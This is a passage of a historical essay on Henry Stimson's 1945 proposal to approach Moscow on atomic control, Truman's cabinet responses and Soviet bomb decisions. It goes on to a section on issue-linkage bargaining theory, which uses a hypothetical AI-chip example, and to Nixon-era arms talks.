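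Stimson said the most important point in the program was that the offer be "peculiarly the proposal of the United States", with British backing. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a plan from a group that included many small nations, and that loose debate at a conference would put them off. France and China could join once the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed, and the agreement could then become part of the United Nations.

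Stimson's reason for wanting the proposal to come from the United States shows that he had not given up on leverage. In the letter he denied that the bomb could serve as a "direct lever" to change Russia internally. In the memorandum he wrote that the world credited the bomb to American initiative and productive capacity, and he called this "a most potent lever" for getting the Soviets to accept his proposals. He still meant to use the prestige of having built the bomb, but now to win an agreement about the bomb itself, which was a smaller demand and more closely tied to what the United States was offering. It is not obvious that Soviet leaders would have felt the difference between a lever and a weapon on the hip, since both reminded them that the Americans had the bomb and they did not.

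Stimson was also vague about timing. He urged Truman not to wait for Russia to change, but proposed approaching it "just as soon as our immediate political considerations make it appropriate". Truman could have accepted the memorandum and still waited weeks to see what Byrnes could achieve in London.

### What he left out

Stimson's largest omission, in both the letter and the memorandum, is inspection. He asked the Soviets to stop work on the bomb without saying how anyone would know whether they had. People in his circle knew the idea of inspection from Bush and Conant's 1944 proposal. Less than two months after the memorandum, Bush included it in his own plan. According to the Department of Energy's summary, countries would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange information on industrial uses and set up inspection before agreeing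 to use atomic energy solely for peaceful purposes.

Bush's sequence requires little trust at the start, because a country that opens a laboratory to visitors risks less than one that stops making weapons. Stimson's plan would have stopped the weapons work first. That would have addressed the arms race directly, before either side had built many weapons, but the two governments would have had to rely on each other's word when they had the least reason to believe it.

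Stimson also did not say who would guard the impounded bombs, what would happen if a government broke the agreement, or whether the halt to bomb "manufacture" would cover the uranium and plutonium inside them. If it did not, a country could have kept producing this material for peaceful purposes, complied with the agreement's wording, and still been able to build weapons quickly after leaving it.

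Stimson was describing an opening approach, not drafting a treaty. He wrote that the approach "might" lead to a halt and "might" provide for impounding, and negotiators could have added inspectors later. But he had no answer to the question he had asked in July, whether any system of control could make it safe to share with a police state. Inspection was the obvious place to look for an answer. Raising it would have tested his hopes early. If the Soviet government had wanted an agreement but refused all visitors, it would have shown how far its secrecy limited what it could promise.

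### The maxim and its exception

The memorandum's best-known sentence comes just after Stimson compares the risks. He told Truman that the chief lesson of his long life was that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", and that the surest way to make him untrustworthy is to distrust him openly. Later admirers have softened the first half. *Henry Stimson's Lasting Legacy*, by Kilborne and Giles, quotes him as calling trust the "best way" and leaves out the Soviet Union.

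The change matters because "only" is hard to defend. People also become reliable because they have signed a contract, someone checks their accounts, or they want to be asked again. Stimson had practiced law and knew this. He was also generalizing from experience with individuals, who may feel shame or gratitude toward a person who trusts them, to a government whose leaders had to worry about rivals, armies and their own survival.

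Stimson's case depends on the hopeful half of his maxim, that trust would make Stalin honest, only where the plan has no safeguards. With inspectors in place, the two governments could have stopped work while trusting each other very little. Without them, Washington would have had to rely on Soviet good faith, and the maxim was Stimson's main reason for expecting that faith to grow. A reader can accept the maxim's warning about open distrust without accepting the hopeful half, and the warning fits his argument that pressure would drive the Soviets to work harder on a bomb.

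In October 1947 Stimson returned to the subject in "The Challenge to Americans", an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He repeated that trusting a man is the way to make him trustworthy, but now made an exception for a man bent on making you his dupe. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes him as also writing that nobody yet knew how much of Soviet policy came from "unreasonable fears" and how much from "twisted hopes". Assuming that both played a part, he said, "we must disarm the fears and disappoint the hopes."

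The exception concedes a good deal, because it makes the maxim useful only to someone who already knows something about the other man's intentions. In 1945 Stimson had offered the maxim as a reason to approach Moscow without first settling what kind of government it was. An honest but frightened partner may respond to trust, whereas a cheat will take advantage of it, and at first both may welcome the offer and sign any agreement. Stimson admitted he could not tell how much of each he was dealing with. The exception therefore strengthens the case for the inspection he had left out, since inspectors could have reassured a frightened government about American intentions and made it harder for a dishonest one to gain by cheating.

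By 1947 Stimson had also changed his account of when the trouble with Moscow began. *Stimson Talks Frankly About Foreign Affairs*, a newspaper summary of his argument, reports that he dated Soviet obstruction and unfriendliness from the spring of 1945, before the first atomic test and months before Byrnes went to London counting on the bomb as leverage. If that date is right, American handling of the bomb may have made relations worse but cannot have started the trouble, and the bomb dominated relations less than Stimson had told Truman. The later hostility does not show that Stimson's September plan would have failed, though, because Truman never made Moscow the direct offer he recommended.

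Stimson also did not return to his July 1945 position that the United States should withhold cooperation until the Soviets had a free press, and he warned against "strong-armed methods" and preventive war. He thought the Soviets expected non-Communist societies to collapse and intended to help bring that about. He believed Americans should prove them wrong by making freedom and prosperity work in the West, and should convince Moscow that it had nothing to fear from them if it was not aggressive. His memoir, *On Active Service in Peace and War*, contains a more hopeful line, which Arms Control Wonk also quotes, about the man who works for the good and believes that it will win in the end. That line is advice about how to live, and it would not have helped Truman decide whether Stalin was frightened or trying to dupe him.

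## The reply from Truman's cabinet and the evidence on Soviet intentions

Truman put Stimson's proposal to his cabinet on 21 September 1945, Stimson's last day in office. Byrnes was still in London, so his under secretary, Dean Acheson, spoke for the State Department. The Truman Library's notes of the meeting record more support than opposition, though the Department of Energy calls the cabinet unenthusiastic. Acheson, Patterson, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and four others agreed with Stimson. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson, Attorney General Tom Clark and Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson opposed him. J. A. Krug, who ran war production, agreed with Stimson but wanted to wait six months for tempers to cool, and two others supported the delay.

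The notes are so brief that it is hard to tell what Stimson's supporters thought they were endorsing. The notes omit his proposals to stop making bombs, impound the existing ones and use none without Soviet and British consent. Truman told the cabinet that he was thinking only of an exchange of scientific knowledge. The members therefore argued mainly about sharing information, the part of the plan that required the smallest concession from the United States.

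Vinson thought even that was too much. He asked whether the United States should give everything and receive nothing, and said that to be consistent it would have to hand over its other military inventions too. He recalled how the country had scrapped its navy after the First World War and then slept until Japan attacked. That comparison was more relevant to the halt in bomb production, which the cabinet did not discuss. Under the Washington naval treaty of 1922, the United States had cut its fleet in return for British and Japanese cuts, and Japan later withdrew. A reciprocal halt could have ended the same way.

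John Snyder, who oversaw the economy's return to peacetime, wanted more study, but he also suggested using the subject to find out how far Washington could depend on other nations to cooperate. Stimson, by contrast, expected that approaching the Soviets would make them more trustworthy. The notes do not record anyone taking up Snyder's idea.

### The written replies

Truman asked the people at the meeting to send him their views in writing. In a memorandum summarized in Nonproarchive's *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), Acheson made a detailed case for approaching the Soviets. He argued that secrecy was futile because scientists in many countries already knew the theory, and no country could protect itself once others had the weapon. He also thought secrecy was dangerous, because the Soviets would see that the Americans, British and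 Canadians were working together without them, and the resulting suspicion would make a long-term understanding impossible.

Acheson wanted to open talks with Moscow, exchange scientific information gradually and collaborate on atomic power. Both sides would renounce further weapons development and accept enough inspection to give each confidence in the other, a provision Stimson had left out. More countries could join over time. Because the first approach would disclose nothing substantial that the United States had not already made public, Washington would lose little if Moscow rejected it.

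In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, published by the State Department, Patterson backed Stimson's plan for two main reasons. The experts had no doubt that the Soviets could build a bomb without help within twenty years at most, and the scientists had warned that a war fought with improved bombs might end civilization. Patterson also pointed out that Stimson had not recommended telling Russia or anyone else how to produce atomic weapons.

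According to Nonproarchive's summary of his letter, Wallace supported a free exchange of scientific information among all the United Nations, which he described as Stimson's proposal. But Stimson had proposed a three-power agreement and warned against starting with a larger group. The Interior Department's memorandum, according to the same source, proposed sharing scientific information freely and renouncing the use of atomic weapons.

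James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, opposed Stimson's approach and had told the cabinet that the bomb was "the property of the American people". According to Nonproarchive, he urged Truman in writing to wait or, failing that, to take the question to the UN Security Council. He compared trying to buy Soviet understanding with the earlier attempt to buy Hitler's.

Forrestal questioned whether Moscow would repay a favor, while Acheson doubted that Washington had much to withhold. If secrecy was bound to fail, withholding information would not keep the bomb from Stalin, however much he resembled Hitler. But that was no reason to help him get it sooner, and Acheson's argument is weaker against a short delay than against permanent secrecy. Forrestal's comparison with Hitler is strongest as an argument against gifts. Britain and France let Hitler take Czech territory in 1938 in return for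 only promises, while Acheson wanted each side to take steps that the other could inspect.

Vinson repeated in his letter that the United States would get no quid pro quo, and gave Soviet secretiveness as an example. According to Nonproarchive's summary, he would consider pooling military information only once other nations were willing to disclose theirs. He was demanding reciprocity on the same issue, so here he was closer to Stimson than their cabinet positions suggested. They disagreed about who should move first and whether Moscow would ever match an American step.

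Anderson doubted that the Russians could build a bomb at all, and credited Americans with a unique genius for technology. According to Nonproarchive, he also asked in his letter why the United States had left Russia out of the project during the war, when the two countries were allies. He thought Truman's first duty was to keep the confidence of the public, which he described as unanimously against sharing. Clark, in Nonproarchive's account, opposed sharing with Russia and wanted Congress to take up the issue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised keeping the secrets for the time being. According to Nonproarchive, they thought that other countries would need several years to develop the plants and techniques, and that a one-sided disclosure might look like weakness without reducing suspicion.

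These opponents wanted to keep the secret, or at least to get comparable information in return. In the summaries, none of them asked for free speech in Russia or a settlement in Poland, so Stimson's positions of June and July had no clear advocate in the cabinet. His critics agreed with his July advice to go slowly but did not adopt his reason, that the Soviet Union had to become freer first.

### "Giving away the secret"

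Within days, newspapers were reporting a proposal that Stimson had not made. Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret* reproduces a New Zealand newspaper's version of a dispatch by the *New York Times*'s Washington correspondent. In this account, Wallace had proposed that the United States, Britain and Canada reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia to show good faith. Russia would then be permanently obliged not to use the bomb against its wartime allies. TIME's *Armaments* reported that Wallace and others argued that the United States should make the bomb available to the United Nations.

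The *Times* dispatch named the wrong author. It also implied that the United States would hand over the means of making a bomb, which Patterson, Acheson and Truman all denied. It described an obligation for Russia alone, while Stimson had proposed that all three governments accept limits. *TIME* replaced his direct approach to Moscow with the international forum he wanted to avoid.

Reporters had some reason to be confused. Stimson himself had written in his covering letter of sharing the atomic bomb with Russia, and Wallace favored a much wider exchange than Stimson did. Still, neither account mentioned that Stimson was prepared to stop making bombs.

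Polls in late September found that about 70 percent of the public, and more than 90 percent of the members of Congress questioned, objected to sharing atomic secrets. The Department of Energy reports these figures but no poll on a mutual halt in production. Americans might have disliked that idea too, especially without inspectors to check on the Soviets. But Truman would now have had to explain that he was not proposing to share secrets before he could defend even a modest approach.

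### From the October statements to the Moscow conference

Truman had set one condition before the cabinet met, and it concerned the bomb rather than Soviet politics. In a radio address on 9 August, which the advocacy group ICAAD quotes in its archive of nuclear documents, he said that the United States and Britain would not reveal the secret until they had found means to control the bomb.

On 3 October Truman asked Congress to support international arrangements under which countries would renounce the use and development of atomic bombs. He named Britain and Canada, but not the Soviet Union, as the first partners for discussion. Five days later, at an impromptu press conference in Tennessee, he said that the United States would not share the engineering details of the bomb with other nations. Stimson had not asked him to share those details, but the remark made international control sound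 less important than it had the week before.

By then Byrnes had tried his own method in London and failed. At a tense moment in the talks, Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference broke up on 2 October with little progress. Byrnes came home disappointed in the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but he did not conclude that Washington should follow Stimson's advice.

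On 10 October Byrnes told Forrestal and Patterson that they must see whether they could "work out a decent peace" before any international discussion of the bomb, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945). He had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman's message mention international consultation, and now planned to plead with the president not to push it. He was again making atomic cooperation wait for progress on other disputes, though in London he had wanted the bomb to help produce that progress.

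Byrnes also worried that Molotov would cite Truman's message and ask to discuss control of the bomb. Washington could have learned something about what Moscow wanted from such a request, but Byrnes expected it only to create difficulties for him. Forrestal asked at the same meeting whether the United States was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

The British pushed for a quick decision because Prime Minister Clement Attlee wanted a common policy. Byrnes asked Vannevar Bush to draft a policy only a week before Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, were due in Washington in mid-November. Truman and Byrnes both liked Bush's plan, which would open laboratories first and ban weapons last. Byrnes especially liked that the United Nations would handle the negotiations, because he would not have to deal directly with the Soviets on matters of substance.

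On 15 November Truman, Attlee and King issued a joint declaration, largely in Bush's words. It proposed a United Nations commission to recommend how to exchange information, set up safeguards and eliminate atomic weapons. The work would proceed in successive stages, so a government could test the others' conduct on a smaller matter before risking a larger one. None of the stages depended on Poland or on Soviet domestic freedoms. But the three leaders had agreed on the plan before taking it to Moscow, so the Soviets first saw it as the joint position of the "Anglo-Saxon bloc" that Stimson had warned about.

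Byrnes took the proposal to a conference of foreign ministers in Moscow, held 16–26 December 1945 (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1945, General*). The Soviets agreed to co-sponsor the commission, provided that it answered to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The General Assembly created it in January 1946. The Soviets had agreed to negotiate but had not accepted any limit on their own atomic work, and later that year they rejected the Baruch Plan, the control scheme the United States proposed to the commission.

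| What Stimson had proposed in 1945 | What was left of it by the end of the year |
|---|---|
| June: settlements in Eastern Europe and Manchuria in return for an atomic partnership | Byrnes still wanted a decent peace first in October, but raised atomic control in Moscow before any peace treaty was ready |
| July: no sharing until the Soviet Union put its constitution into effect | The advice to go slowly, with safeguards in place of Soviet freedoms |
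| September: an approach without political conditions | In force, but more than three months after Stimson urged it |
| September: a direct American proposal to Moscow | Agreement with Britain and Canada first, then a United Nations commission |
| September: a mutual halt in production, with existing bombs impounded | Elimination of weapons as a later stage, and no halt in the meantime |

Seven members of the House of Representatives who had just toured Europe still wanted to attach political conditions to American money. They called for withholding a loan from the Soviet Union until, among other things, it had met its obligations to withdraw troops from occupied countries. They also wanted aid to depend on freedom for American correspondents, books and newspapers in the parts of Eastern Europe that Moscow controlled. The Soviet news agency reported this in a secret bulletin, the Wilson Center's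 *TASS Digest, 'The Mexican Press about Byrnes' Statement; etc.'* (1945). So even if Truman had offered atomic talks without political conditions, Moscow would have heard such conditions from members of Congress at the same time.

### What Moscow had already decided

Stalin made his main decision about the bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and three weeks before Stimson's September memorandum, when he signed a decree setting up a crash program. The Wilson Center has published it in translation as *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945). The decree created a Special Committee under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, to supervise everything from uranium surveys to the production of an atomic bomb. The committee had its own budget and could set the program's funding, workforce and materials.

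The decree also barred anyone from demanding information about the work without special permission from the State Defense Committee, which Stalin chaired. Most Soviet officials could not ask what Beria's plants were doing, so admitting foreign inspectors would have required a drastic change in the rules. Another clause required Beria to organize intelligence work abroad to get fuller information on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, so Stalin was not relying on Truman to share anything.

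The decree also covered uranium deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. That made the June bargain over Eastern Europe even less promising, because Moscow now wanted uranium from the region to build its own bomb.

Soviet atomic work was already three years old. According to The New York Review of Books, a Soviet physicist noticed during the war that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred a secret project and urged Stalin in April 1942 to start one too. Spies had meanwhile obtained a British scientific report that judged a bomb feasible. In September 1942 a decree, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (Wilson Center, 1942), ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume fission research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The attempt to hide the American project had helped to reveal it, which is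 a good example of what Acheson meant when he called secrecy dangerous.

But Stalin gave this work limited support for most of the war. *Stalin and the Bomb*, by the Stanford political scientist David Holloway, describes how that changed. According to a 1995 summary of the book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Stalin, Beria and Molotov did not understand how much the bomb would matter in world politics, even after Klaus Fuchs had reported that the Americans were about to test one. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin feared that the bomb had altered the balance of power. He told Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific leader, "Ask for whatever you like. You won't be refused."

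The use of the bomb, rather than Byrnes's behavior in London, therefore turned a modest Soviet program into a crash effort. Stimson's September advice might have been more timely if he had given it before Hiroshima.

### How Stalin read the American position

Holloway thinks Stalin saw the attack on Hiroshima as directed against the Soviet Union. In *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, an interview with American Experience, he says Stalin thought the Americans wanted to limit Soviet gains in the Far East and make Moscow easier to deal with in Europe. Stalin responded by becoming more difficult, because he expected one concession to lead to demands for more. Molotov's question about the bomb in Byrnes's pocket and the failure of the London conference both fit this account.

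This supports Stimson's warning about pressure but raises a difficulty for his remedy. Stalin believed that concessions revealed weakness, so he might have taken a sudden offer from Truman as proof that Molotov's toughness had worked, and told him to ask for more.

Moscow followed the American debate. The Wilson Center's *TASS Digest, 'Byrnes' Statement at a Press Conference; etc.'* (1945), a secret bulletin of 11 October preserved in Stalin's papers, includes a British proposal to give the atomic secret to the Security Council in return for inspection everywhere. The next day's digest relayed a Washington newspaper's criticism of Truman's refusal to share technical methods. The newspaper predicted that the Russians would take the refusal as pressure and work even harder on a bomb. The same digest gave Groves's new estimate that another country would need five to twenty years. These bulletins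 show what reached the Soviet leadership, but they contain no reply from Stalin and do not show whether the American statements affected him.

Soviet leaders said little in public about wanting control. In a speech on 6 November, Molotov promised that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy too. According to TIME, Byrnes said that Russia had not asked to be let in on the secret. He may have been right, but Moscow had reasons not to ask. It was getting much of what it wanted from spies, and a request would have looked like an admission of weakness. In a somber speech at the Bolshoi Theater in February 1946, Stalin described war as inevitable while imperialism existed and tied this to investment in heavy industry and science. Holloway believes that Stalin did not want a war and that Western readers were too alarmed by the speech.

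Fear may not have been Stalin's only motive. In an essay on Japan and the bomb, the Wilson Center describes him as wanting the weapon mainly as a mark of great-power status, and as less impressed by its military use. If so, an American promise not to attack would not have addressed much of his reason for wanting the bomb. A joint proposal by the three wartime leaders might have offered the Soviet Union some status, as Stimson's did by dealing with Moscow before involving France and China. But it would also have left the Soviet Union as the only one of the three countries that had never made or helped make a bomb.

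The Soviet program did not slow during the negotiations of 1946. On 21 June, a week after the United States presented the Baruch Plan, the Soviet government set out work on two bombs in a resolution that the Wilson Center publishes as *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946). The first, a copy of the American plutonium device, became the bomb tested in August 1949, and the second was a counterpart of the Hiroshima bomb. Stalin cared more about getting a weapon soon than about how sophisticated it was.

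### Was there a missed chance?

Historians disagree about this partly because they look for the chance for cooperation at different times. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), emphasizes Roosevelt's wartime choice to keep an atomic partnership with Britain rather than approach Moscow as Niels Bohr had urged. Bernstein likewise complains that many studies begin with Truman and neglect the assumptions and fears he inherited. On their accounts, Truman could still have changed course in September 1945, but it was late, and he would have had to reverse a policy that had excluded the Soviets for years and give them less reason to resent that exclusion.

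Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) emphasized American pressure in 1945. Gill's review quotes his argument that from at least mid-March Stimson consistently expected the bomb to add great power to American diplomacy. Stimson's words about a master card and Byrnes's about his hip pocket leave little doubt that both men thought this way. But their words do not show that Stalin would have cooperated if the two men had thought differently. Showing that would require evidence from Moscow, and the Soviet archives were closed when Alperovitz wrote.

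*The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, uses newer Soviet evidence and is much less hopeful. A Times Higher Education review (2009) concludes from the book that Moscow had no counterpart to Henry Stimson. Stalin was determined to build the bomb whatever it took, and he would have rejected any system that required him to surrender it to an international authority, regardless of Washington's tactics. Craig and Radchenko think the weapon itself was the largest obstacle, because neither state could accept even a 1 percent chance that the other would cheat. If they are right, neither of Stimson's approaches could have secured an agreement, because some doubt would have remained with either a freer Russia or a trusted one.

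They also argue that publicity about Soviet atomic spying made any plan that trusted Moscow politically ruinous for Truman. The public learned of the spying in February 1946, after Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, defected in Canada the previous September. Truman therefore had more freedom in the autumn of 1945 than a few months later, though polls already showed public opposition to sharing secrets.

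Documents show that Stalin had ordered a bomb before Stimson finished his memorandum, so the Soviet program cannot have been a response to Truman's failure to adopt Stimson's proposal. Truman never made the direct offer that Stimson recommended, so the Soviets never had the chance to refuse it. They later rejected the Baruch Plan, but that is limited evidence of how they would have answered Stimson's offer, because the plan had different terms and came after months of worsening relations.

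The evidence does not show how Stalin would have answered an American offer in September. The decree of 20 August proves that he wanted a bomb, but a government can start a weapons program and still be willing to trade it away. The United States itself went on producing bomb material while its officials wrote plans for control. A leader would have signed that decree whether he feared the American monopoly or meant to have a bomb whatever the Americans did. Even Holloway calls his analysis of Stalin's nuclear policy "inevitably incomplete and provisional", in a passage Conquest quotes in *The Project*.

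The second kind of leader still seems more likely. Stalin had lived through the German invasion, and he would have had to accept the United States remaining the only country with experience of building the weapon. An early postwar study in ICAAD's archive assumed that the Russians would try to break the monopoly: "History offers no example of a powerful country resigning itself voluntarily to such inferiority."

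For this reason Stimson's full plan was too risky in September 1945. The United States would have stopped its own production with no way to see inside Beria's plants, which the decree ordered Soviet officials to keep closed. Acheson's version risked far less, because Truman would have given away almost nothing by asking Stalin that autumn to exchange scientific visits and discuss inspection. A serious reply would have given Truman a reason to take the next step, and he could have treated a flat refusal as support for Forrestal's suspicions.

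## How linkage works in bargaining, and its record with Moscow and Beijing

Truman never offered Stalin the bargains Stimson proposed in June and July 1945, so nobody can tell how Moscow would have answered. Later American governments tried linkage, with very uneven results. They tied arms talks to Vietnam, trade with the Soviet Union to Jewish emigration, and tariffs on Chinese goods to human rights. Much of the theory that helps explain those results dates from 1979 to 1983, when several scholars worked out how joining two issues changes a negotiation.

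### When adding an issue makes a deal, and when it breaks one

According to Tollison and Willett's *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979), most of the well-known attempts at linkage came from countries trying to extend their power on one issue to others. A government that could veto an agreement on one issue would use the veto to win something on another. Tollison and Willett used the economics of exchange to argue that linkage can also let governments complete more agreements that benefit both. Each may want something that the other can give up with little loss, but if they negotiate the issues one at a time, one side loses on each and refuses to agree.

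In this invented example, state A leads in AI and state B is its rival. The numbers measure each state's gain or loss compared with no deal.

| Proposal | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A safety accord | +4 | −1 |
| Licenses for B to buy A's chips | −2 | +5 |
| **The accord and the licenses together** | **+2** | **+4** |
| A different safety accord | +4 | +3 |
| Political reform in B | +2 | −10 |
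| **The different accord and the reform together** | **+6** | **−7** |

B would sign the first accord only if A licensed the chips, and A would license them only in return for that accord. Both should sign a deal that combines the two, because it leaves each state better off. A and B would sign the second accord without linkage, since each gains from it. If A also insists on political reform, B would end up 7 worse off than with no deal, so it would refuse and both would lose an accord they wanted.

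Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, describes both effects. Adding an issue can create or enlarge what he calls a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let a stronger party gain while the other loses. He warns that extra issues bring complexity and other drawbacks, which the sums above leave out.

To rescue the second package, A would have to offer B something else to make up for B's loss of 7. If A lost as much from these concessions as B gained, A's own gain of 6 would become a loss. Cleverer bargaining won't help, because B loses five times as much from the reform as A gains. In the first package, by contrast, A gives up 2 to provide something worth 5 to B.

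In July 1945 Stimson would have disputed the +4 for A, because he doubted that an accord with a police state could work. But new evidence can change such a judgment. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, argues that governments redefine what counts as an issue, and link issues differently, as their knowledge and objectives change. If inspectors learned to verify an agreement without a free press, for instance, a demand for press freedom would become a separate matter that A could drop.

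### Threats, cheating and who goes first

Suppose A says it will sign the second accord only if B reforms. If B refuses and A keeps its word, A gives up 4 and B gives up 3, so B can expect A to drop the demand. Even if B fully believed the threat, it would refuse, because it would rather have no accord than lose 7. A smaller demand has a better chance. If A asked B only to release some prisoners, B would lose 2 by releasing them but still come out 1 ahead, so it might agree if it thought A would otherwise refuse to sign.

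A can threaten to withhold chip licenses much more convincingly, because licensing leaves it 2 worse off and refusing leaves it no worse off. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American sanctions threats, applies similar reasoning to foreign aid. Cutting aid generally hurts the sender far less than restricting trade does, but it can still hurt the target badly, so the target has more reason to believe the threat. By the same logic, a threat to withhold a safety agreement is less convincing when the agreement also protects the leader.

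Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, notes that the credibility of a threat also depends on whether the act can be undone. Killing a hostage is irreversible, but a government that refuses to open talks can open them next month. It risks little by refusing, and its rival has a reason to wait.

Even the mutually profitable package can easily fail, because each state gains more by breaking its side of the deal. Once A has licensed the chips, B gains 5 by keeping them and ignoring the accord, instead of 4 by honoring it. A gains 4 if it gets the accord and withholds the licenses, instead of 2 if it grants them. If each state follows its own interest, they end up with no deal, although both prefer the package. Stein calls the solution mutual linkage, in which each side makes its conduct depend on the other's.

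That works best when the exchange repeats, because each side can punish cheating by stopping its own part. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) models punishments that cross from one issue to another in this way. In the example, if any cheating ended the exchange for good, B would gain an extra 1 in the round when it cheated and lose 4 in every later round. It would therefore keep the bargain if it valued each round at least a fifth as much as the one before. A would gain 2 and then lose 2 in every later round, so it would have to value each round at least half as much as the one before. The leader is more tempted to cheat here, a possibility that its own officials may overlook.

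These sums assume that each side notices cheating at once. If B could break the accord secretly for years while the chips kept arriving, it would gain much more by cheating. Chips that A has already shipped are also hard to get back. So linkage can give B a reason to sign, but A still needs a way to check that B complies. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that whoever goes first must trust the other side, unless both act at the same moment. Linkage can reduce the trust that a deal needs, but it rarely removes the need.

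### Arms talks, Vietnam and the Middle East

In the late 1960s, Moscow linked arms control to other disputes before Washington did. Lyndon Johnson pressed for a strategic arms agreement in the last two years of his presidency, but Soviet leaders delayed it by tying it to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the Office of the Historian. They eventually proposed that talks begin on 30 September 1968. But Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and Johnson postponed the talks.

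Richard Nixon then reversed the roles. The State Department volume *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970* includes a conversation on 2 January 1969 between Henry Kissinger, his incoming national security adviser, and Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer posing as an embassy counselor. Kissinger told Sedov that the new administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before committing to arms talks.

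Nixon explained his reasoning in a letter of 4 February to the secretaries of defense and state, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He wrote that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another could not coexist for long. Johnson's officials had tried compartmentalization, which meant protecting agreements from quarrels elsewhere. Nixon thought this might suit cultural or scientific exchanges, but not the most important issues. He feared that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while staying intransigent elsewhere, and noted that disarmament talks had followed the invasion of Hungary within nine months. He wanted to keep the option of holding no arms talks at all.

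Two days later Kissinger gave reporters a more modest version. In the 1950s, he said, people had argued that governments must settle their political disputes before they could limit arms. A later school treated arms control as almost independent of politics. Ten years of negotiation on that basis had produced some agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but arms and tension had both grown. He could easily think of many incidents in the previous twenty years that had political causes, but found it hard to think of one caused by the balance of arms. Kissinger said Nixon wanted enough progress on political disputes to show good faith, not a settlement of every one.

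This left Moscow to guess what would be enough. Later that month Nixon told congressional leaders that political progress was not a condition for progress on arms, and he told Charles de Gaulle, the French president, much the same. But he also told de Gaulle that an arms agreement without political progress would create "a sort of euphoria of peace". Because he denied setting a condition, he did not have to enforce one, and the Soviets could make a small gesture and hope that it counted.

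On 11 June 1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Secretary of State William Rogers told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States was ready to start arms talks on 30 or 31 July. There was still no settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East. Kissinger met Dobrynin the same day and continued to use linkage, now with larger incentives. In his *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin, June 11, 1969* (Kissinger, 1969), he reports saying that a massive improvement in relations depended on ending the Vietnam War, and that there was no prospect of a summit without a settlement. Dobrynin complained that the Americans always seemed to link things.

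Linkage may have achieved something by then. Dobrynin said that Washington had moved carefully, opening talks on the Middle East and some discussion of Vietnam before it offered arms talks, and that nobody had rushed it. But a diplomat's compliment is weak evidence, and opening talks on the Middle East fell far short of achieving peace there.

On Vietnam, Moscow may have been unable to deliver what Washington wanted. In April, according to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1969), Dobrynin had described American and Soviet interests there as "practically identical". In June he said that North Vietnam's leaders believed they knew their own needs better than Moscow did. Kissinger answered that the Soviet Union supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's military equipment, and Dobrynin asked whether he wanted Moscow to give Hanoi an ultimatum.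 Nixon had acknowledged to de Gaulle that Moscow's position was delicate because of the Chinese, who were competing with it for influence in Hanoi. Moscow would have had to pressure an ally at war in return for talks that Washington also wanted.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, write that the Soviet force of land-based missiles grew rapidly while the two sides negotiated, so delay worked against Washington. They also describe narrower bargaining that worked better. Moscow wanted a treaty limiting only missile defenses, which would have let it keep modernizing its missiles. Nixon insisted on also freezing some offensive weapons, and used the planned American defense system, Safeguard, as leverage. Dobrynin conveyed Moscow's agreement in principle in February 1971, and the two governments announced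 the breakthrough on 20 May.

That was same-issue reciprocity, but Kissinger was also using linkage. He believed that Moscow badly wanted an agreement on the status of Berlin, and he was ready to hold up the Berlin talks, even at the risk of bringing down the West German government. Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* lists the results of his private exchanges with Dobrynin: the approach to SALT in May 1971, a Berlin agreement in September, a summit announcement in October and Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972. The Berlin pressure may have helped, as may Soviet economic trouble and Moscow's fear of China, both of which Nixon thought gave the Soviet leaders reasons to seek a deal.

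Kissinger had made the summit conditional on peace in Vietnam, but it went ahead during some of the heaviest fighting of the war. North Vietnam launched an offensive on 30 March 1972, and Nixon responded by bombing Hanoi and mining Haiphong harbor. American bombers accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). Leonid Brezhnev still received Nixon and signed the SALT agreements with him on 26 May. By then both men wanted the arms deal more than they wanted to punish each other over Vietnam. Nixon and Kissinger had hoped that agreements would give Moscow a stake in good relations, and the Soviet decision to go ahead is some evidence that they did. But for the summit to happen, Moscow had to overlook the war and Washington had to abandon its condition.

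### Trade for emigration

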